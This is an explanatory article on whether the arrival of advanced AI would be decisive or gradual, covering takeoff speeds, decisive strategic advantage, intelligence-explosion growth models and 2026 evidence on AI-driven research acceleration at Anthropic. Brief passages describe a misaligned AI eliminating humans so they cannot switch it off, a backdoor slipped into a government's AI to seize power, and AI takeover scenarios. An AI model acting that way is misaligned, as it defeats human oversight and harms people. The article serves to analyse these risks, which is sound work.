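# Whether the arrival of advanced AI would be decisive or gradual, and whether defensive AI could stop hostile AI

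## The questions and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) may come to outperform people at nearly every intellectual task, including the design of further AI. Researchers who expect this disagree about how control over the future would then change hands. Some expect one short episode, after which a single government, company or machine holds power that nobody can take back. Others expect a long series of smaller shifts among many firms, states and AI systems, with no single moment at which anyone wins. A second dispute, which depends on the first, is whether people could rely on their own AI to stop a dangerous AI built by someone else.

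Three claims often appear together in these arguments, though a person can accept any one and reject the rest. The first is that the transition to advanced AI will be decisive, meaning that a short episode will settle who or what holds lasting control. The second is that good AI can beat bad AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects this because he thinks well-intentioned people will have more money and talent behind them. The third is that such a victory would leave human uncertainty about values unresolved. People disagree about what is good, and many are unsure of their own answer, so a "good" AI has to take its values from somebody in particular.

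### Takeoff, advantage and control

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Usage has since shifted. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, described a "soft" takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with a century of change happening in one to ten years, which is moderate by Bostrom's definition. In the newer usage, which is handier, a takeoff of weeks or months is fast and one of several years or more is slow.

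Takeoff measures AI's ability, not its use. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, treat how fast AI gains ability and how fast society absorbs it as separate disputes. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts have since moved much earlier, so the dates themselves are of little use now, but the 69 years between them still give an idea of how far apart people can place the two events.

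A takeoff might happen through an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. Researchers use growth models to study how sharply it would accelerate.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor, human or AI, to dominate all others if it chooses. Kokotajlo thinks a group with a well-behaved AI might hold such a lead and choose not to conquer anybody. The lead must belong to a single actor. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, pointed out that all the copies of an AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without conferring a decisive advantage, because different owners would direct different copies.

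*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can control the main features of its domain and prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The definition covers much more than dictatorships. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a moral code that everybody followed and enforced on newcomers, or a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise stayed out of sight. Bostrom allows that a singleton could form slowly, as support grew for some way of ending arms races, so it doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage. An actor that has such an advantage may also never form a singleton.

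Lock-in is the state in which nobody can replace the prevailing values or rulers anymore. It could immediately follow a decisive transition or come at the end of a gradual one, in which control shifts through many steps and no single step settles the outcome.

### Speed and decisiveness

A fast takeoff and a decisive transition can each happen without the other, though people often conflate them because speed helps a leader. If progress keeps accelerating, a project that starts slightly behind may be hopelessly inferior by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. But in Grace's summary of Bostrom, the size of the gap also depends on how readily ideas spread, whether a government regulates or seizes the winnings, and how easy it is to stay ahead.

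Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, popularized the fast and decisive case, in which one AI improves its own design, uses the improved design to find the next improvement, and within weeks or less can overpower everyone else.

Kokotajlo's scenario is slow and decisive. Over several years the leading AI companies "go quiet" and hoard their discoveries while the whole world speeds up. The front-runner never leads by more than about a year, but by the end things move so quickly that a lead of months is worth as much as a lead of years or decades used to be. Kokotajlo later described a serious flaw in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. When everybody innovates faster, a lead measured in months automatically shrinks. The scenario remains coherent, but the case for its being likely is much weaker.

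*Tales of Takeover in CCF World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sketches a fast takeoff without a decisive moment, based on a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. In its scenario, within months of the first AI as clever as the cleverest humans, millions of people have AI help and hand large parts of the economy over to it. AI has become much more capable in a short time, but no single owner dominates.

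*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the slow and gradual case the accumulative hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and the displacement of workers each do limited damage, but together they weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse that society cannot recover from. The collapse may be quick, but the transition is not decisive, because the same shock would have done little to a healthy society. The earlier damage determined the outcome, and no single part of it did so alone. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with a "decisive" risk and applies that word only to catastrophes, but a short episode that settled control could also end well.

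### Misused and misaligned AI

Hostile AI is AI that works to harm or overpower people. It arises through misuse or misalignment. An AI's principal is the person or group on whose behalf it acts, and the AI is aligned if it reliably tries to do what its principal intends, whatever the principal's aims. Misuse is the use of an aligned AI to do harm, for example by a terrorist. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its principal never intended. Kasirzadeh retells Bostrom's well-known example of an AI that is ordered to maximise the production of paperclips and eliminates humans so that they cannot switch it off, or turns their bodies into paperclips.

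In *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) sort expert opinion partly by how decisive experts expect advanced AI to be. Proponents of the dominance doctrine predict that the first actor to build superintelligence will keep control of it and so gain a decisive strategic advantage. Those who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but they expect its builders to lose control of it. Those who hold the third, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over much human work without overturning geopolitics.

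Misused AI and misaligned AI call for different defences. A person directs a misused AI, so defenders can keep dangerous models away from that person, threaten retaliation or make an arrest. They can also defend themselves with a copy of the same model, since it will work as readily for them as for the attacker. Few of these measures work against a misaligned AI, whose developers may be as surprised by its behaviour as anyone. The defences in that case are training and testing before deployment, and confinement and monitoring afterwards. A copy of the same model is a poor defence because it may have the same fault. Some measures, such as fixing software vulnerabilities, help against both.

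The two can also mix. Amadori and colleagues mention a backdoor that an engineer or a hacker might slip into a government's AI to seize power from within. Such a system would look misaligned to the government, but it would be obeying whoever planted the backdoor.

Defensive AI is AI that people use to prevent, detect, stop or repair the harm that hostile AI does. How much of it they need depends on the offence–defence balance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this balance loosely, as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders, and warns that work on defensive AI may also speed up attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on cyberattacks, traces the term to military studies and defines it more precisely, by comparing the investment each side needs to win. By this definition, if defenders must spend three dollars to offset every dollar spent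 on attack, the balance favours attack, but defenders with five times the attackers' budget would still hold them off.

Strategy-stealing also depends on resources. It is the idea that a side with a given share of the world's resources can keep the same share of influence by copying its rival's best strategy.

The claim about values also involves moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral view is correct. This differs from disagreement, since two people can disagree while each is certain, and a person can be uncertain without disagreeing with anyone.

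### From Good to Bostrom

Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machine thinking, once begun, would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The mathematician I. J. Good explained how this could happen in a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, and he thought it more likely than not that such a machine would arrive in the twentieth century.

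*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though people now cite a passage from it mostly as a warning.

The famous passage is about the first such machine and leaves out its rivals. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, discussed a world with many such machines in a talk at Stanford in October 2007, part of which a reader transcribed below Grace's notes. In an early version of the claim that good AI can beat bad AI, he suggested that people would probably think too slowly to monitor AIs, but that AIs could monitor each other under a constitution they all had an interest in upholding.

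In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans a sudden takeover of the world. He asked why an investor would believe the plan. The nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a set of tools. His team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that effective tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

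Yudkowsky attributed the difference to recursion. Natural selection and then the human brain made better and better products, but their own workings barely changed; people invented science but could not rewrite the cortex. An AI that could redesign itself down to the machine code would have no such fixed part. Hanson answered that this theory was new and untested, and that it fitted history badly. Farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did, whereas Yudkowsky's account appears to predict that the arrival of humans would have raised them far more.

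Engelbart's failure is weak evidence for either Hanson's or Yudkowsky's view, since people still did all the thinking on his team. Hanson's list of the conditions under which one competitor pulls far ahead of the rest is more useful. A runaway winner is more likely when designs depend on a few crucial choices, or when early wins make later wins easier. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's products make it less likely. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, so their disagreement was largely about which of the conditions AI would meet.

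Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then split the problem into two questions, whether one project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's notes on an earlier chapter. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which could be enough of a lead in a fast takeoff. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, replied that new technologies normally spread because an inventor usually gains more by selling a technology than by hoarding it. Anyone who expects AI to give one small group control of the world therefore has to explain why AI would be an exception.

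### Why the answers depend on one another

If the transition is decisive, a defensive AI must exist and be strong enough to act before a hostile one wins. Kokotajlo imagines a project that aligns its AI and then uses its lead to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised rivals. Such a defender has to stop every challenger, which is most of what Bostrom means by a singleton. The claim about values therefore matters most here, because the defender's values at that moment may be the ones that last. Bostrom adds that a bad state today faces competitors, loses emigrants and can learn from better neighbours, while a bad singleton would face none of these checks.

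In a gradual transition, being first gives a much smaller advantage. The defender has to keep winning for years against attackers who also improve. By definition, no single loss is fatal, so the outcome depends on whether repair keeps pace with damage. If any loss were fatal, a defender that wins 99 contests in 100 would have only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred contests (0.99 to the hundredth power). A gradual transition also gives people time to notice that a defender has the wrong values, which helps if they can still change those values.

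*The Polarity Problem* connects the questions through a thought experiment in which each new artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) has a one-in-ten chance of being aligned. If the first AGI takes control, the chance that an aligned one is in charge is ten per cent. If twenty AGIs coexist instead, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one is aligned rises to 88 per cent. On average, however, two aligned AGIs would face eighteen misaligned ones, and the outcome would depend on whether so small a minority could protect anybody. If the chance of alignment is nine in ten, a first AGI that takes control still has a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned, while a group of twenty would have, on average, eighteen aligned AGIs that could potentially defend against two misaligned ones. Independence is a generous assumption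 in both cases, since developers copy one another's methods and may copy one another's mistakes.

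## How fast AI research could speed itself up

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the speed of an AI's improvement as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, which is high when a lot of work produces only a small gain. Progress speeds up if optimisation power grows faster than recalcitrance and slows down if recalcitrance grows faster.

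While people do nearly all the work, research effort grows only as fast as companies can hire and train researchers. Once AI does a good share of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself supplies most of the effort. If recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, stays constant after that, capability doubles at regular intervals, and if it falls, the intervals get shorter. But if the easy discoveries run out quickly enough, progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

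Bostrom's fraction helps organise the problem, but nobody can measure recalcitrance directly. Economists who study research can, however, estimate a related quantity.

### The feedback model

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI systems could do every task in AI research while the number of computer chips stayed fixed. In their simplest version, one AI writes a paper a month, and two papers contain enough efficiency gains for the same chips to run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AIs would need three months to write the six papers, and four AIs would need four and a half months to write the eighteen. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows toward a halt.

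Suppose instead that each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, so the first takes two papers, the second three and the third four and a half. These doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and in the model infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but in this one it gets harder more slowly than the workforce grows.

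The general version replaces the count of papers with cumulative research effort, C, and the number of AIs with the level of software, A, which stands for how much useful thinking the fixed chips can do. In suitable units,

A = C^r

where r is the return to research, or the number of times software doubles each time cumulative effort doubles. Automated researchers supply the effort, so C grows at a rate proportional to A. To double A, they must multiply C by 2^(1/r), which means that every doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. A workforce twice as large does that research, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore lasts

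2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before it. If r is exactly 1, doublings arrive at a steady pace. If r is above 1 they get shorter, and if it is below 1 they get longer.

If r = 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the one before, so the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.0 months. The lengths form a geometric series that sums to 6 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. Software is 32 times better after 20 months and about 1,000 times better after 26. At 29 months the model predicts infinite progress, so it must stop describing reality before then.

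With r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before. The first four take 6, 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months. A 32-fold improvement takes about five years, and a 1,000-fold improvement takes about 27 years.

Even with r below 1, software could improve a lot within a few years if it is improving fast enough at the start. Eth and Davidson estimated in early 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and they think full automation might cut this to a month or two by adding a very large workforce. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model able to do all the research could use the same chips to run millions of copies. The first such models might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, though, in which case the workforce would start out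 much smaller. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient within a year, which Eth and Davidson compare, very roughly, with the annual progress of leading systems in early 2025 from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the whole infinite series is over in less than three months.

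### Estimates of the return to research

People already do AI research, so researchers can estimate r before AI takes over that work by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The research group Epoch AI did this for several kinds of software, using the number of researchers in a field to measure effort. The table lists Epoch's central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, and shows what each would imply in the model above.

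| Kind of software | Estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until the model predicts infinite progress, if the first doubling takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 | never |
| Linear programming (used for planning and scheduling) | 1.1 | 0.94 | about 8 years |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 | about 33 months |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.77 | about 26 months |
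| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 0.61 | about 15 months |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. Its estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.8 (5th percentile) to 2.4 (95th percentile), so the true value could be on either side of the threshold.

A cruder estimate covers algorithms of all kinds. The typical class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 4, but the researchers who calculated this figure advise readers to distrust it.

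Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate of r for two reasons. First, better training methods multiply the gains from later fine-tuning and from software that lets a model use tools. Eth and Davidson think this could as much as double r. Second, efficiency measures miss entirely new abilities, and counting those might double r again. Their best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4.

Finally, they cut this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Some of the progress that the calculation attributes to researchers may have come from that growth. The upward and downward adjustments are judgement calls based on much less data than the figures they modify, and the final range includes both a marked slowdown and a runaway acceleration.

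### Compute, slow experiments and physical limits

The formula A = C^r has no term for computing power ("compute"). Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a larger workforce may have to wait for the same chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure how serious this problem is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which describes how easily a laboratory can use one in place of the other. The two are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1 they are complements, like cars and drivers, and a shortage of either holds back research.

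If compute and researchers are complements, fixed compute caps useful research effort, however many automated researchers there are. In the model above, C would eventually grow linearly instead of accelerating, and each doubling of A would take longer than the last at any value of r. A strict bottleneck would therefore prevent a software-only explosion even if Eth and Davidson's most optimistic estimates of r were right.

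Whitfill and Wu estimated how easily compute can replace researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over those years compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. On a simple reading, compute can replace researchers, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. But the companies' best models were also growing, so an experiment at close to full scale needed more and more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw compute, the elasticity was about zero. Taken literally, that means extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

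Neither result is solid. There are only 27 observations, and the authors lacked separate figures for research compute. They assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could badly distort the second estimate. If raw compute were the right measure, as the first estimate assumes, accounting for model size should not have changed the answer, but doing so reversed it.

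How fast AI research could speed itself up depends heavily on whether experiments have to be large. Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could mostly avoid large experiments. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Automated researchers could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and concentrate on improvements that need little compute, such as better tools.

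Whitfill and Wu answer part of this well by pointing out that being able to learn from runs a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand, but only once. It doesn't change the conditions for an explosion unless researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs. Eth and Davidson themselves mention another difficulty. Each increase in the scale of hardware may have brought its own easy discoveries, and there would be no such increases with a fixed supply of chips.

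Training a leading model may also take months, and an AI that can improve its successor only a little would have to wait for each one to finish. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an intelligence explosion without preventing it, since developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could make training three times as fast and still allow a model ten times as large. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the self-improvement loop, including the delay between research and deployment and the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. In this model, the loop becomes self-amplifying when the research system as a whole crosses a stability boundary, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

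Physical limits mean that there must be some best possible software for a fixed number of chips, and r must fall to zero as researchers approach it. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability, because humans are only the first species on Earth able to do science. Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes the distance to this limit as a main input. Another is the diminishing return to parallel labour, meaning that a thousand researchers working at once achieve less than one working a thousand times as long. The simple formula also leaves this out.

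It also assumes that AI already does all the research. Until then, better software both lets the same chips produce more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these as two separate effects. Because research needs all its tasks done, the ones left to people can hold up the rest. The paper leaves out the compute bottlenecks that Whitfill and Wu studied, so it covers only one of several obstacles.

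In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a condition that covers most of these cases. Suppose algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Past discoveries may make new ones harder to find, but more efficient algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. If the net effect is to raise the rate of discovery by more than 1 per cent, the acceleration sustains itself. In the simple model, this means r is above 1. In more complex models, the strength of the feedback loop can change over time, so an acceleration may start and then run into a shortage of people, data or compute.

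Even if machines could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. I. J. Good was therefore wrong to think that one would "unquestionably" follow.

Cunningham and colleagues also quantify their condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' scores on many tests. They calculate that a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimate that each one-point rise has actually increased productivity by 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. By that estimate, AI was speeding up its own development in September 2026, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They also found signs that the effect was getting stronger, though they stress how uncertain both the data and the model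 are.

### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

The return to research is hard to observe from outside an AI company. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently grows by about 3 per cent a year and takes over twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even in Christiano's slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has.

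Christiano mainly argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. Companies would use the slightly worse one because it would be profitable, so the economy would speed up before the most powerful systems arrived. A common objection is that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, yet human technology is vastly more advanced. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers try to make every model as useful as they can.

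Yudkowsky challenged the test in a written debate with Christiano in 2021. He doubted that economic output would give warning, since regulation and other obstacles keep new technology out of much of the economy. He thought AI might become very capable while housing, medicine and transport changed little, until a system arrived that could act without anyone's permission. He also thought that abilities could cross a threshold. Since his 2008 debate with Hanson, he had compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which adding a little uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows by itself.

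The point about regulation weakens the test more than Christiano's argument. If AI improved smoothly for ten years while regulators kept it out of most industries, and output jumped when they relented, that would count as a fast takeoff under the test even though the technology had developed gradually. The threshold at r = 1 is harder for Christiano to dismiss. In the feedback model, progress looks almost identical at r = 0.95 and r = 1.05 for the first few doublings, but it eventually slows in the first case and keeps accelerating in the second.

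### Anthropic's acceleration

The most direct evidence on the loop so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was highly uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

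The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores of unreleased models rule out the explanation that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, without a lasting change in pace. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue for that explanation.

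However, the figure depends on the method. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison.

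METR's best guess is that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique like this can speed up progress even without AI's help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

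METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more of it. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

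Tadepalli uses an equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this equation, AI would have to multiply Anthropic's research labour by about 3.5 to double the pace with no additional compute. Doubling both labour and compute would also double the pace. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) that AI was very unlikely to be as useful to Anthropic as having its staff work four times as fast. Either AI became far more useful over the following six months or, as Tadepalli argues, extra compute caused much of the speedup.

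This is partly a dispute about accounting, since Tadepalli describes the company as buying the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. But it also affects how fast progress can go, because a feedback loop that needs more chips in every cycle can't run faster than companies can obtain them. That is much slower than the software-only explosion in Eth and Davidson's model.

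The speedup from AI also looks smaller in measures closer to finished research. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in the code each engineer contributes per day and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The models themselves improved about twice as fast as before. Some of the difference must be exaggeration, but the measures would also differ in this way if writing code had become quick while other parts of research had not.

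Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material, redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the missing details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help other developers go faster too. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's staff also disagreed among themselves on some points.

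Anthropic had already set a warning threshold at roughly this speed. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said that its models had not reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already reached the threshold.

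A doubled pace confirms that AI's work now feeds back into AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about r, because handing tasks to AI adds labour, and extra labour speeds up progress whether r is 0.7 or 1.5. If r is 0.7, the pace would rise as long as AI kept taking over more tasks, then begin to fall once no tasks were left. METR's staff saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, which is some evidence that acceleration will continue. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and they have little confidence in it.

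### Forecasts at the end of 2026

METR's report alarmed Christiano, among others, though he had defended slow takeoff for years. In October he had told reporters, including BetaKit's, that within roughly six to eighteen months there might be AI systems that humanity would struggle to defeat if they turned against it. In November, after METR's findings came out, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development down. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that he changed his mind because of METR's report and how well AI had begun to do at research problems in mathematics and computer science. Christiano said his most obvious past mistake was expecting slower progress than occurred.

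Christiano's reasoning closely follows the feedback loop. In lectures that month, he predicted that AI would automate AI research much as it had already begun to automate mathematics, and that progress would become much faster within a year or two. He says that any estimate of the risk of an AI takeover, including his own, expresses somebody's subjective opinion. The same is true of his one-in-three figure, which isn't the output of a model.

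If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and the economy took off soon afterwards, world output would not have time to double over four years first, so the takeoff would count as fast by Christiano's own test. It could still count as slow if businesses took many years to put the new systems to use.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Whitfill and Wu cite a 2024 study of the feedback model by Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns to research might be high enough for an explosion, though the evidence was mixed. Christiano and Erdil were answering different questions over different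 periods, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a one-in-five chance of an explosion within about two years is not a small risk.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dispute how much we can learn about AI's effects from such forecasts. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI changes society more than AI's abilities will. They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

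Other evidence makes that gap plausible. METR measured a doubling on well-specified tasks only. Cunningham and colleagues likewise separate the "narrow" abilities AI needs to optimise its own algorithms from the "broad" ones most of the economy needs, and point out that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones following. A company could then have a real feedback loop in its laboratories while its product still disappointed hospitals and law firms.

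Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect institutions to keep AI out of much of the economy, as Yudkowsky did. They think the delay gives society time to adapt, while Yudkowsky thought it removes the warning that an economic boom would have provided. The delay is likely to be longest where AI needs the cooperation of many outsiders, such as doctors, judges, regulators and customers, and shortest inside an AI company, which can put a new model to work on its own research the day it finishes training. Slow institutions are therefore a much better reason to expect gradual effects on the economy than to expect gradual progress in AI itself.

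## When a lead becomes dominance

If progress inside an AI company can run well ahead of the wider economy, the leading company might pull away from everyone else. For its lead to become a decisive strategic advantage, it has to keep rivals from copying or stealing its work for long enough to matter. It also has to turn its AI's ability into economic or military power before its rivals join forces or attack.

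### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose capability doubles at regular intervals and a rival follows the leader's path some months behind. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead is half a doubling, which makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every month, the same lead is six doublings, which makes the leader 64 times as capable.

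| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage over a rival 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 9 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 6 months | 1.4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 3 months | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
| 1 month | 8 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 512 to 1 |

Capability here could mean how much useful thinking each side's AI can do on the same chips. A rival behind by 1.4 to 1 could make up the difference by buying about 40 per cent more chips, but a rival behind by 64 to 1 would need 64 times as many.

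The figure of 64 to 1 is based on the rival staying six months behind while progress speeds up. Whether that happens depends on who benefits from the speed-up. Suppose the leader builds an AI that cuts its doubling time from twelve months to one, and keeps that AI to itself. The rival needs six months at the old pace to build the same thing. Meanwhile the leader doubles six times, so its advantage, which was 1.4 to 1, grows to 64 to 1. Now suppose the leader sells access to the AI instead, and everyone speeds up together. The rival is still half a doubling behind, so the leader's advantage stays at 1.4 to 1, but half a doubling now takes two weeks instead of six months.

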